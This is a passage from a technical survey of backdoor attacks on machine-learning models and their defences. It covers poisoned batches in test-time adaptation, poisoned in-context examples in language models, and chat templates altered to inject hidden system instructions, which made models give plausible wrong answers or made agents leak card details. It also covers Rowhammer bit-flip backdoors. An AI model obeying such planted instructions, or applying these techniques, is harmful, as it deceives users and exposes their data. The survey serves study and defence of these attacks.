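| Sample-wise attack (Nguyen and Nguyen) | Initial parameters | No | No | Change answers to inputs with a trigger |

In their comparison, Nguyen and Nguyen list FCA as working without other users' inputs, but the published algorithm computes its loss on the unaltered inputs in the batch, so the attacker must have those inputs or similar ones. Wu's group had already tested DIA with training images in place of the other users' inputs. With 10 malicious images out of 200, the attack still succeeded in 84% to 100% of trials on noisy ImageNet-C photographs.

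### Adding a trigger

Researchers had put triggers into unlabelled data before 2026. In *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (2024), the attacker poisons unlabelled examples that someone else will use to adapt a model to a new kind of data. BadNets linked the trigger to the target by changing the labels of the altered examples. This attacker has no labels to change, so the link is weaker. The attacker also doesn't know the original model or the adaptation method.

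Nguyen and Nguyen's attack takes place inside a running service instead. The attack, which they call sample-wise, is meant to change only the answers to inputs that carry the trigger, whatever their class. Class-wise attacks change the answers to a whole class of inputs. One might, for example, make a model label every stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An operator could notice this without knowing any correct answers, because the target label would turn up far too often.

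The attacker starts with some images and a copy of the initial, clean model, such as a public checkpoint, and searches for a small perturbation to each image, at most 16/255 in any colour value. The attacker does this by repeatedly simulating the attack on the copy. In each simulation, some images serve as the victims' inputs and receive the trigger, some carry the perturbations, and the rest serve as ordinary users' inputs. The attacker chooses the roles and their proportions at random each time, so that the perturbations do not depend on one particular batch.

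Write $V$ for the mock victims, $S$ for the images that carry the perturbations $\delta$, and $B$ for the ordinary images. As before, $T$ adds the trigger and $y^{*}$ is the target label. The attack loss is the usual classification loss on the triggered images, with the target in place of the correct label:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = \mathrm{CE}\Big(f\big([T(V),\, S+\delta,\, B]\big)\big|_{V},\; y^{*}\Big)$$

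The square brackets mean that all three groups pass through the model as one batch, and the bar means that only the answers for $V$ count. The perturbations are not on those images at all. They affect the loss only because they change the mean and variance that all the images share. For one channel, the gradient for the perturbation on image $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \delta_j} = \sum_{i \in V} \frac{\partial L_{\text{attack}}}{\partial z_i}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \mu}\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial h_j} + \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \sigma^2}\frac{\partial \sigma^2}{\partial h_j}\right)\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial \delta_j}$$

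If the model used saved values for $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, both terms in the bracket would be zero and the attacker would have nothing to optimise.

The stealth loss compares the model's probabilities $p$ for the ordinary images in a clean batch with those in the attacked batch:

$$L_{\text{stealth}} = \mathrm{KL}\Big(p\big([V, S, B]\big)\big|_{B} \;\Big\|\; p\big([T(V),\, S+\delta,\, B]\big)\big|_{B}\Big)$$

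KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. As in AnyDoor, "normal" behaviour means what the model would have done without the attack, so the attacker needs no correct labels.

Nguyen and Nguyen compute both losses on the initial model and leave out TENT's update of the scale and shift, although they say that they simulate adaptation. The attacker therefore does not need to know which adaptation method the service uses. The omission also suggests that the backdoor consists mostly of the batch's distorted mean and variance, which would explain why the attacker's inputs must be in the same batch as the victims'.

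### Putting attack success first

The two losses conflict because both depend on the mean and variance that triggered and ordinary images share. The perturbations have to shift these statistics to change the answers for triggered images, but the shift also affects ordinary images, which the stealth loss penalises. Nguyen and Nguyen compared the two losses' gradients at every step and found that they pointed in opposing directions 99.9% of the time. For the attack to be selective, the shift must affect triggered images more than ordinary ones. This presumably happens because the trigger gives images unusual values in some channels.

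Standard methods for balancing two objectives look for a compromise. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that this is wrong for an attacker, since a well-hidden attack that fails is worth nothing. They keep each update close to the attack gradient and use the remaining freedom to improve stealth. With $a$ for the gradient of the attack loss and $c$ for that of the stealth loss, they choose the direction $d$ that solves

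$$\max_{d}\;\min_{0\le w\le 1}\;\big(wa+(1-w)c\big)^{\top} d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert d-a\rVert_M \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a\rVert$$

The minimum over $w$ prevents a decrease in one loss from masking an increase in the other. The constraint keeps $d$ near $a$. The subscript $M$ marks a modified distance that gives more weight to movement from the attack direction towards the stealth direction as the two gradients conflict more.

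Because $d$ differs from $a$ by at most half of $a$'s length, the angle between them is at most 30 degrees. A small enough step along $-d$ therefore always reduces the attack loss. This guarantee no longer holds once the attacker clips the perturbation to the 16/255 limit, but only about 3% of clipped steps failed to reduce the loss.

### Results

Nguyen and Nguyen tested the attack on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. They used five adaptation methods (TENT, RPL, EATA, SAR and DeYO), all of which update the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation. The trigger was either a faint wave pattern over the whole image or a set of patches in its four corners. About 5% of the inputs were victim samples carrying the trigger. In the main tests, the attacker supplied half of each batch of 200.

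For comparison, they optimised the losses from RTTDP and FCA through the same rehearsals. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR, in per cent, across the five adaptation methods.

| Dataset and trigger | No attack | RTTDP, adapted | FCA, adapted | Sample-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, wave | 2.9–3.1 | 22.8–37.7 | 52.0–63.3 | 89.6–95.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C, patches | 2.8–3.6 | 32.7–60.6 | 50.2–59.0 | 79.3–93.3 |
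| CIFAR-100-C, wave | about 0.1 | 30.2–41.9 | 43.7–54.5 | 66.9–81.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C, patches | 0.8–1.0 | 64.8–77.8 | 71.0–80.8 | 88.0–93.5 |
| ImageNet-C, wave | 0–0.1 | 37.1–54.1 | 86.7–96.0 | 95.2–97.0 |
| ImageNet-C, patches | about 0.1 | 21.0–32.7 | 72.0–85.7 | 88.5–92.5 |

The column for no attack shows that the trigger does almost nothing by itself. The model gives the target label for triggered images in a few per cent of cases at most, so nearly all of the success in the last column depends on the attacker's inputs. (A rate of 3% with ten classes also suggests that the team left out images already in the target class.)

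Much of the improvement came from the rehearsals. Without them, RTTDP and FCA never exceeded 9% on CIFAR-10-C and scored zero on ImageNet-C. With them, FCA came within a few points of the new attack on ImageNet-C with the wave trigger. The new way of combining gradients made more difference on CIFAR-10-C, where the team tested it separately with the wave trigger and averaged the results over the adaptation methods.

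| Method | ASR | Entropy drift | Augmentation inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack loss only | 87.4% | 0.245 | 20.1 |
| Both losses, simply added | 37.7% | 0.078 | 5.8 |
| PCGrad, a standard balancing method | 38.6% | 0.153 | 10.2 |
| CAGrad, another standard method | 48.7% | 0.165 | 11.0 |
| Attack first, with ordinary distance | 79.9% | 0.218 | 16.6 |
| Attack first, with modified distance | 91.0% | 0.225 | 20.2 |

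Simply adding the losses ruined the attack, and the two standard methods did little better. Keeping the update close to the attack gradient restored most of its success, and the modified distance restored the rest. On ImageNet-C, however, the team set the factor controlling this modification a thousand times lower than on the other datasets. At that setting the modified distance is almost the same as the ordinary one, so the high success rates there must have other causes.

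### How well hidden the attack is

The last two columns of that table measure stealth without requiring correct labels. Entropy drift compares the model's confidence on untriggered inputs with and without the attack. Augmentation inconsistency compares how often the model changes its answer when someone slightly alters an image, again with and without the attack. Zero would mean the attack made no difference, so lower values are better for the attacker.

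By these measures, the stealth loss achieved little in the final method. Entropy drift was 0.225, against 0.245 for an attack that ignored stealth, and augmentation inconsistency was no better. The methods that scored well on stealth had lost more than a third of the attack's success. The stealth loss had a clear benefit only for how often the model gives each label. On CIFAR-10-C, the divergence from normal label frequencies was 0.006 for the new attack and above 0.03 for FCA, and the attack-only version also produced visible spikes. An operator who watches for a sudden excess of one label would probably miss the new attack, but might catch it by watching confidence or consistency. Nguyen and Nguyen do not test a detector with a threshold, so it is hard to say how large a drift would raise an alarm.

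None of these metrics measures clean accuracy. A model that started to confuse cats with dogs in both directions could keep the same label frequencies and confidence while getting many more answers wrong. Nguyen and Nguyen justify their choice on the grounds that an operator has no labels for checking accuracy. That is a good reason to test whether label-free monitoring would catch the attack, but the benchmark images do have labels, so they could also have reported the attacked model's accuracy on untriggered images, as DIA did for its stealthy version. Without that figure, it is unclear how much of the adaptation gain ordinary users keep during the attack.

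### Conditions for success

The main tests favour the attacker by letting them supply half of every batch. When the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, average success fell to about 60%. When it was usually close to 10%, success fell to about 38%. With a 5% share, DIA succeeded in more than 92% of trials on ImageNet-C but only about a quarter on CIFAR-10-C. DIA's attacker could see the victim's input and the current model, and could use images with any pixel values. On a busy service, an attacker would have to send many inputs to make up even a tenth of each batch, and keep sending them for as long as triggered inputs might arrive.

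Success also rose with the number of triggered inputs in the batch. When 5% of inputs are triggered victims, a batch of 200 contains about 10. An attacker who sticks a patch on one street sign might produce only one triggered image per batch, so the attack could be weaker than the main results suggest.

On CIFAR-10-C, the attack's success also depended on the model. With the wave trigger, it succeeded in 89.6% to 95.9% of cases for ResNet-32, the network in the main tests, but 40.6% to 76.1% for the larger ResNet-50. On ImageNet-C, the attack worked about equally well on both. Stronger corruption generally made models easier to attack. For TENT on CIFAR-100-C with the wave trigger, success rose from 55.4% at the lowest severity to 76.7% at the highest. Adaptation is most useful on badly corrupted data, so the models that benefit most from it may also be the most vulnerable. The attack also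 worked without a visible trigger, as a subtle warping of the image succeeded in 80.8% to 99.7% of cases on CIFAR-10-C. Nguyen and Nguyen also tried several existing defences, but none stopped the attack completely.

All five adaptation methods use batch normalisation, and the attack's gradient depends on it. A model that normalises each input separately would give the attacker no shared mean or variance to distort, but it could still be poisoned through its weights. Cong's group was able to lower the accuracy of TTT models without batch normalisation because TTT updates a large part of the network on each input. But that attack was untargeted, and making the damage depend on a trigger would be harder.

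Language models, for example, generally do not use batch normalisation. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack on language models that train themselves while in use. The model answers a question several times, treats the majority answer as correct, and updates its weights to make that answer more likely. Prompts that an attacker inserted into the data strengthened the model's existing tendencies, so a safe model became safer and a vulnerable one became more harmful. Prompts that combined a harmful request with a reasoning question had a larger effect and also made the model worse at reasoning. These changes affect the model's general behaviour and do not depend on a trigger, so they show that an attacker can influence a language model through its adaptation, but not that an attacker can plant a backdoor this way.

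## Setting the backdoor in examples or the chat template

A language model can learn a conditional behaviour from its prompt, with no change to its weights. An attacker can put examples that follow a hidden rule in the prompt, or state the rule there as an instruction. In *Rethinking Reasoning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call attacks through examples "active", because the model has to work out the rule, and attacks through instructions "passive", because it only has to follow it.

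### Poisoned examples

A user can get a language model to sort film reviews into positive and negative by putting a few labelled reviews in the prompt before the review to classify. The model infers the task from these demonstrations, which researchers call in-context learning. An attacker who can add to the demonstrations, for instance through a widely shared prompt, inserts a few that contain the trigger and give the target label. In ICLAttack (2024), the trigger can be the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and the target label "negative". The model then tends to label any review containing that sentence negative, but still classifies other reviews as before.

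BadChain, also from 2024, poisons worked examples. Each poisoned example contains a question with the trigger, correct reasoning, and then one extra step, such as multiplying the result by some number. When a new question contains the trigger, the model copies the extra step. Its final answer is wrong but follows from its reasoning, so checking whether the two contradict each other often fails to detect the attack.

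### Two competing concepts

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, explain these attacks by supposing that the model learns two concepts from a poisoned prompt: the task, $\theta_{\text{task}}$, and the attack, $\theta_{\text{att}}$. Its answer is a mixture of what each concept would produce, weighted by how strongly the prompt suggests it. For demonstrations $S$ and an input $x$,

$$P(y \mid S, x) = P(y \mid x, \theta_{\text{task}})\,P(\theta_{\text{task}} \mid S, x) + P(y \mid x, \theta_{\text{att}})\,P(\theta_{\text{att}} \mid S, x)$$

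Ren and colleagues assume that on a triggered input the task concept always gives the correct answer and the attack concept always gives the target. Only the weights then matter, and they derive a limit on the probability that the attack succeeds:

$$P(\text{success}) \le \frac{1}{R+1}, \qquad R = \frac{P(\theta_{\text{task}} \mid S)}{P(\theta_{\text{att}} \mid S)}$$

If the prompt suggests both concepts equally, $R$ is 1 and the limit is 50%. If it suggests the task nine times as strongly, the limit is 10%. With $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean demonstrations, the ratio depends on three factors:

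$$R \;\propto\; \frac{P(\theta_{\text{task}})}{P(\theta_{\text{att}})} \cdot \left(\frac{P(y^{*} \mid T(x), \theta_{\text{task}})}{P(y^{*} \mid T(x), \theta_{\text{att}})}\right)^{m} \cdot \left(\frac{P(y \mid x, \theta_{\text{task}})}{P(y \mid x, \theta_{\text{att}})}\right)^{n}$$

The first factor depends on the probability the model assigns to each concept before it processes any examples. The second measures how well each concept explains the poisoned examples, and the third does the same for the clean ones. A defender cannot change the first two factors but can add clean examples. Suppose the attack starts with a 90% chance of success, so that $R$ is 1/9, and each new clean example is twice as likely under the task concept as under the other concept. Six new clean examples multiply $R$ by 64, which lowers the limit on the attack's chance of success to about 12%.

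The account is more useful as a guide to what helps or hurts the attack than as a guarantee. The proof treats the two weights as independent, although with two concepts they must add up to 1. If the task concept always gave the correct answer, a single mislabelled example would be impossible under it, which would make $R$ zero and the limit 100%. The direct evidence for two concepts is also thin. On one small model, OPT-1.3B, Ren's group found that poisoned demonstrations led to output probabilities similar to those from written instructions describing the task and the attack. That fits the hypothesis, but a model that learned a single combined rule might behave the same way.

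### Adding clean examples

The ICLShield defence adds correctly labelled examples to the prompt. Half are the examples most similar to the existing demonstrations, judged by the model's internal representations. The defender doesn't know the trigger, but text that resembles the poisoned demonstrations may also resemble the trigger, and a correct label on such text is evidence against the attack concept. The other half are the examples the model already labels correctly with the most confidence when given the poisoned prompt. In a test on one model, selecting by confidence alone cut the ASR from 92.2% to 38.5%, selecting by similarity alone cut it to 43.9%, and combining the two cut it to 36.0%. The improvement slowed after six added examples.

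The table shows results against ICLAttack on SST-2, which has film reviews in two classes, and AG News, which has news stories in four. The first two rows are averages over four older open models with 1.3 to 20 billion parameters.

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-type open models, SST-2 | 83.9% → 79.7% | 74.3% → 28.1% |
| Same four models, AG News | 70.7% → 58.5% | 59.6% → 10.2% |
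| LLaMA-2-7B, SST-2 | 92.6% → 93.4% | 93.3% → 33.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, SST-2 | 94.7% → 94.4% | 47.6% → 17.2% |
| OPT-66B, SST-2 | 87.6% → 68.6% | 100% → 76.4% |
| GPT-4o, SST-2 | 98.4% → 98.3% | 7.2% → 3.9% |
| GPT-4o, AG News | 89.5% → 88.9% | 11.8% → 2.3% |

On the LLaMA models, ICLShield reduces the ASR by about two thirds with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the four older models lose 12 percentage points of clean accuracy on AG News, and OPT-66B loses 19 on SST-2 while the attack still succeeds three times in four. This is possibly because neither selection rule balances the labels, so the added examples may push the model towards one class. Every prompt in these tests was poisoned, so ICLShield's effect on accuracy when the prompt is clean is unknown.

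Ren and colleagues report an average relative reduction of 85% for the closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on AG News, but the attack had hardly worked on these models to begin with.

Against BadChain on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the defence cut the share of answers with the attacker's extra step from 86.3% to 14.9% for LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 98.3% to 64.3% for LLaMA-3-8B. Clean accuracy is not reported for these tests. Based on the formula, an adaptive attacker might respond by adding more poisoned examples. There may also be subtler ways around both selection rules, because they rely on the poisoned demonstrations, which the attacker wrote.

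### Poisoned reasoning in newer models

Like GPT-4o, other capable models can resist mislabelled examples. In the BadTemplate study, Wang and colleagues tested one to three poisoned demonstrations as a baseline. With three, Llama-3.1-70B gave the target label to 52.3% of triggered film reviews, but half the reviews belonged to that class anyway.

*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) found that BadChain, which poisons the reasoning, added its extra step to more than 80% of triggered answers from two reasoning models released in 2025, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B. The formula for $R$ suggests why poisoned reasoning may work better than poisoned labels. A capable model already classifies film reviews with high confidence, so a few odd labels have little effect, but it may be uncertain whether a particular kind of arithmetic problem ends with an additional step.

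Truong and Le's defence changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. Another model writes about 1,000 training examples, half of them clean and half poisoned. The responses to the poisoned examples point out the suspicious step and the trigger, then solve the problem normally. The defender fine-tunes the model on these examples, then trains it again on pairs of good and bad responses, where the bad ones include false alarms on clean prompts. After the first stage, the model wrongly flagged 13.4% of clean prompts and its clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 76.5%. The second stage reduced false alarms to 1.0% and raised clean accuracy to 91.7%.

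Their comparison on GPT-OSS-20B and GSM8K shows how badly some defences do on one of the two rates:

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 93.9% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| Asking the model to look for contradictions | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Removing improbable words | 64.8% | 87.9% |
| Shuffling the reasoning steps | 32.6% | 68.7% |
| Shuffling steps and words | 2.2% | 31.6% |
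| Critical-CoT | 0.4% | 91.7% |

Critical-CoT is the only method here that scores well on both. Truong and Le say that their test triggers did not appear in the defensive training, but they give the same two triggers as examples when describing the training set, so the test may have been easier than it looks. The defence carried over between arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, even though the attacker's extra step differs between them. It does not cover triggers that are a topic or an intention rather than an odd phrase, and it requires access to the weights.

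### An instruction in the chat template

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages from three roles: the system (usually the operator's standing instructions), the user and the assistant. The chat template joins these messages into one text and marks who wrote each one. Developers train models to give system messages more authority than user messages, so the template is a good place for an attacker to add an instruction.

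Write $C(m)$ for the text that the original template produces from a conversation $m$, $u$ for the latest user message, $t$ for the trigger phrase and $\pi$ for the attacker's instruction. The altered template in the attack by Fogel and colleagues is

$$C'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi + C(m) & \text{if } u \text{ contains } t \\ C(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the plus sign means that the instruction comes first, as a system message ahead of the operator's own.

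In the second case, where the trigger is absent, the model receives exactly the text it would have received from the original template, so by definition the backdoor does no harm. AnyDoor and the attack on adaptation lack this guarantee because both change what the model computes for ordinary inputs. The first case guarantees only that the model receives the instruction, and researchers have to measure whether the model obeys it.

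### Results on questions and agents

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen open models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the original or altered template with or without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The instruction hidden in the altered template was to give plausible but wrong answers.

With the altered template and the trigger, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. The wrong answers were fluent and believable. One, for example, was that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when his father had wanted him to become a priest. In the other conditions, accuracy differed from the clean baseline by 1.7 points on average, and the trigger phrase probably accounts for much of that. In repeat runs of three models on four different inference engines (the programs that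 run a model), changing only the template moved accuracy by at most 1.2 points, while adding only the phrase moved it by up to 3.4.

Within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models followed the hidden instruction more often. Accuracy on triggered questions was 19.2% for the smallest Llama and 0.2% for the largest. But Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% of triggered questions correctly, so size and family both matter. Fogel's group suggests that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit, but notes that the study does not establish a causal link.

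A second instruction was to include the attacker's web address. The models did so in about 90% of triggered answers when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model included the address in the other conditions.

The team then tested three models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools. They counted how often the agents did what the attacker wanted on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench.

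| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, original template | Agent Security Bench, altered template, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 17.2% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, the attack success rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%. Results with the trigger varied more than they did for factual questions. On Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS-20B often picked the attacker's tool even with a clean template, so the backdoor only doubled how often it did so.

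Qwen3-8B resisted best on both benchmarks. In nearly half of the failed attacks against it on AgentDojo, it reasoned about the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction. In another 28% it ran out of space to reason, and in 15% it got the attacker's account number wrong. Fogel and colleagues conclude that the low attack success rate is a side effect of how the model reasons. They expect, but did not test, that an instruction with the tool call already filled in, as the other two models received, would close much of the gap.

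The agents' results on ordinary tasks are also noisier. With the altered template but no trigger, the share of AgentDojo tasks that the three models completed fell by 3.3, 3.3 and 7.4 percentage points. The team attributes this to variation between runs, which is reasonable because the prompts are identical by design. Still, the evidence for no measurable loss comes mainly from the factual questions.

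Two demonstrations used real agent software. In one, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to a server the researchers controlled in all four trials that reached a checkout page, and in none of the three that did not. The trigger was wording on the checkout form, so nobody had to type it. In the other, a coding agent added a link to the attacker's script when the developer asked it to make a web application "production ready". These trials show the attack can work in practice, but they are too few to estimate a success rate.

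### BadTemplate

Wang and colleagues' attack also alters the template, but their template adds the same instruction to the system message every time. The instruction tells the model to give the target label if the input contains the trigger, so the model, rather than the template, has to check for the trigger.

| | Fogel and colleagues | BadTemplate |
|---|---|---|
| What checks for the trigger | The template | The model |
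| Prompt without the trigger | Identical to the original | Contains the added instruction |
| Harmless without the trigger | By design | Only if the model applies the condition correctly |
| Tasks | Factual questions, web addresses, agents | Text classification |

Clean accuracy hardly changed on most of the five datasets. The main exception was Mistral-Small on a balanced set of spam and legitimate text messages. With a single word as the trigger, the ASR was 99.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 77.3% to 51.8%. These figures would be expected if the model gave nearly every message the target label, with or without the trigger. This failure cannot occur when the template itself checks for the trigger.

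BadTemplate calculates ASR with the looser formula, which includes inputs already in the target class. Phi-3.5's 47.0% on film reviews, a two-class task, is therefore not a success. For the three models that Wang's group treats as closed, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, ASR was between 91% and 100% on all five datasets, far above what class frequencies could explain. The group could not change these services' templates, so it typed the instruction into the system prompt instead. The results show that the models follow such an instruction, but not that an attacker could insert one into the services.

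### Why filters on user input miss the instruction

A typical input filter reads the user's message before the template runs. At that point the message contains only what the user wrote, perhaps including an ordinary phrase such as "please answer precisely". The template adds the attacker's instruction afterwards, so no filter in that position can detect the instruction, however much the filter is improved.

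The experiments instead tested defences that mark or surround untrusted text in an agent's prompt. On AgentDojo, marking outside data as untrusted made no measurable difference. On Agent Security Bench, two similar methods lowered the attack success rate on Mistral-8B only from 83.0% to 78.7% and 82.0%. A third, which warns the model against injected instructions, lowered it to 36.2% but is impractical because it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks. Fogel and colleagues describe the hidden instruction as out of reach of such defences, but the third result shows that a defence can weaken it.

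Neither the argument nor the tests rule out a filter that runs after the template has built the prompt. A program that reads the finished prompt would have the instruction in its input, as would methods that mask parts of the prompt to see whether the answer changes. BadTemplate puts the instruction in every prompt, so the program could check any of them. The conditional template adds it only when someone uses the trigger, so the program would have to check a prompt that contains the trigger. A filter on the model's output might also catch a strange web address, but not a believable wrong date.

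### Checking the template against the original

An altered template is much easier to inspect than altered weights because it is readable text. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a downloaded model file and compares a short fingerprint of it with that of the publisher's copy. If the fingerprints differ, the tool lists the added or removed lines. It detects any change to the text, even one whose purpose is well disguised, so it should catch both Fogel and colleagues' own attack and BadTemplate. It does not change the model or prompt, so it does not reduce clean accuracy. These conclusions follow from how the comparison works, as the team did not report detection or false-alarm rates for a large collection of files.

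A check of the chat template has to use the file that will run. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) showed that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, displayed only the template from the first file in a repository. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the compressed version that most people download. Hugging Face replied that this was a matter of how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, said that users are responsible for choosing trusted models.

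Even when done correctly, comparing a template with the publisher's original requires a trustworthy original, and it would miss a template that was already malicious when the publisher released it. It also does not detect poisoned examples, a tampered system prompt or a backdoor in the weights. Harmless changes get flagged too, and they are common because organisations often edit templates to add their own instructions or support tools. A company that needs no such changes can skip the comparison by loading the publisher's template instead of the one in the file.

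Automated scanning would not need an original, but it has done poorly so far. Files from both attacks passed Hugging Face's security scans, which look for malicious code, not malicious instructions. Wang's group also asked GPT-4o to judge 40 altered templates, five times each. It flagged them in 15 of 200 attempts, with no false alarms on clean templates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model might do better. Fogel and colleagues propose looking for templates that test the user's message for a particular phrase and then add a system instruction. They say this would have caught their own files, though an attacker could disguise the pattern. This method might also miss BadTemplate, which contains no such test.

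The only large survey, Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, found no attacks in circulation. It collected data on about 156,000 models as of January 2026, all in GGUF, the file format that Fogel's group also studied. Templates in the files sometimes differed from those in the repository's description, but the differences were stylistic or reflected the software that each version was for. These harmless differences support the worry about false alarms. The survey is weaker evidence that attacks are absent, because Hodgkinson reduced the collection to roughly 50 unique templates worth inspecting, whereas Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, counted around 2,600 models with distinct templates on the same site that month. The two counts may use different definitions, but if the survey grouped similar templates together, it could have missed an addition of fewer than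 ten lines, which is the size of the change in Fogel's attack.

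## Setting the backdoor by changing weights in memory

An attacker can add a backdoor to a model by changing its weights after the computer has loaded them into memory. This leaves the model file untouched, so a company can check the file and its chat template, find both genuine, and still run a model with a backdoor.

### What one flipped bit does

Working memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory restores it many times a second. If activity in neighbouring cells drains a cell too quickly, or if ageing or radiation disturbs it, a 1 can become a 0 or the reverse. Attackers can use Rowhammer to cause such errors deliberately. If the changed bit is part of a weight, the model then calculates with the wrong number.

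How wrong the number is depends on which bit flips. A full-precision weight takes up 32 bits, with one for the sign $s$, eight for the exponent $e$ and 23 for the fraction $m$. Its value is

$$v = (-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1+m)$$

Li and colleagues use the weight 0.75 to show how much the position matters. The first row below adds the smallest change possible.

| Bit that flips | 0.75 becomes |
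|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.75000006 |
| Second-highest bit of the fraction | 0.875 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.5 |
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about 2.5 × 10³⁸ |

The first change makes no practical difference, and the last would probably wreck the model. Many deployed models are quantized, meaning they store each weight as a small whole number, often in 8 bits. Flipping one bit then changes the stored number by a power of two from 1 to 64, or by 128 if it is the sign bit. A single flip can't produce an enormous weight, but flipping a high-order bit can still do serious damage.

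### How a flip becomes a backdoor

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class $c$ by multiplying each internal feature $a_j$ by a weight and adding up the results:

$$\text{score}_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, a_j$$

Suppose a flip raises the weight between one feature and the target class from 0.75 to 1.5. If that feature is 0.1 in an ordinary image, the flip raises the target's score by only 0.075, which will rarely change the prediction. If a trigger raises the feature to 10, the same flip adds 7.5 to the score. The trigger also changes the other classes' scores through this feature, but by less if their weights for it are smaller.

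The attacker has to compute a trigger that fits the altered weight. In BadNets, the attacker could choose almost any pattern, because training taught the network to detect it. Here there is no training, so the trigger has to exploit a feature the network already has.

### From 84 flips to one

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced this kind of backdoor, and *ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) greatly reduced the number of bit flips needed. Both attacked 8-bit networks. OneFlip, from Li's group, needs a single flip in a full-precision network. The results below are for ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The starting accuracies differ because each team used its own trained network.

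| Attack | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 84 | 91.9% → 82.3% | 91.9% |
| TBT | 413 | 91.9% → 89.1% | 93.2% |
| ProFlip | 12 | 93.1% → 90.3% | 97.9% |
| OneFlip | 1 | 87.45% → 87.44% | 99.96% |

In its best-known result, TBT flipped 84 of a network's 88 million bits, which more than doubled the network's error rate on ordinary images. Keeping the drop in accuracy on those images below three percentage points took about five times as many flips. ProFlip stayed under that limit with 12 flips by changing one weight at a time and stopping once the attack worked well enough.

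TBT and ProFlip assume that an attacker can flip any bit. On a real memory chip, only a small share of cells can be flipped, and their positions differ from chip to chip. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, called simulated attacks "often unrealistic in practice" and carried out the first complete bit-flip backdoor attack on actual hardware. To work within the hardware's limits, their attack changes at most one bit in each page, a small block of memory that the computer manages as a unit.

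OneFlip makes the attacker's task easier still, because only one vulnerable memory cell has to match a useful bit. Li and colleagues report an average ASR of 99.6% across four datasets, while clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points. One of the networks was a vision transformer, so the attack is not limited to older designs. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a single-flip attack on quantized models, so neither full-precision nor quantized storage rules out this kind of attack.

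### Flips the attacker did not choose

Disturbing memory to flip one bit may also flip other vulnerable cells. In a full-precision model, one stray flip in an exponent can ruin the accuracy that the attacker wants to preserve. ROBBIN, an attack that Roy and colleagues published in August 2026, accounts for these extra flips. It uses a record of the flips that a particular chip produces and evaluates each possible change by the combined effect of all the flips it would cause.

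The team tested ROBBIN on CIFAR-10 with two networks and three memory modules from different manufacturers. They report an attack success rate (ASR) close to 90% with clean accuracy above 83%, but readers also need the accuracy before the attack to judge how much was lost.

| Network and number format | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | 90.7% | 85.4% on average | about 90% |
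| ResNet-20, 32-bit | 90.2% | about 85% | about 90% |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | 93.6% | 91.4% on average | above 90% |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | 93.3% | above 85% | above 90% |

ResNet-20 lost about five percentage points of clean accuracy, so it made roughly 50% more mistakes on ordinary images. The 8-bit VGG-16 lost about two points. An operator who regularly sends labelled test images to the running model could notice a five-point fall, but not a loss as small as OneFlip's. In a smaller test on ResNet-50, a deeper network, ROBBIN's ASR was 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on ImageNet, and clean accuracy fell by just under four points on each.

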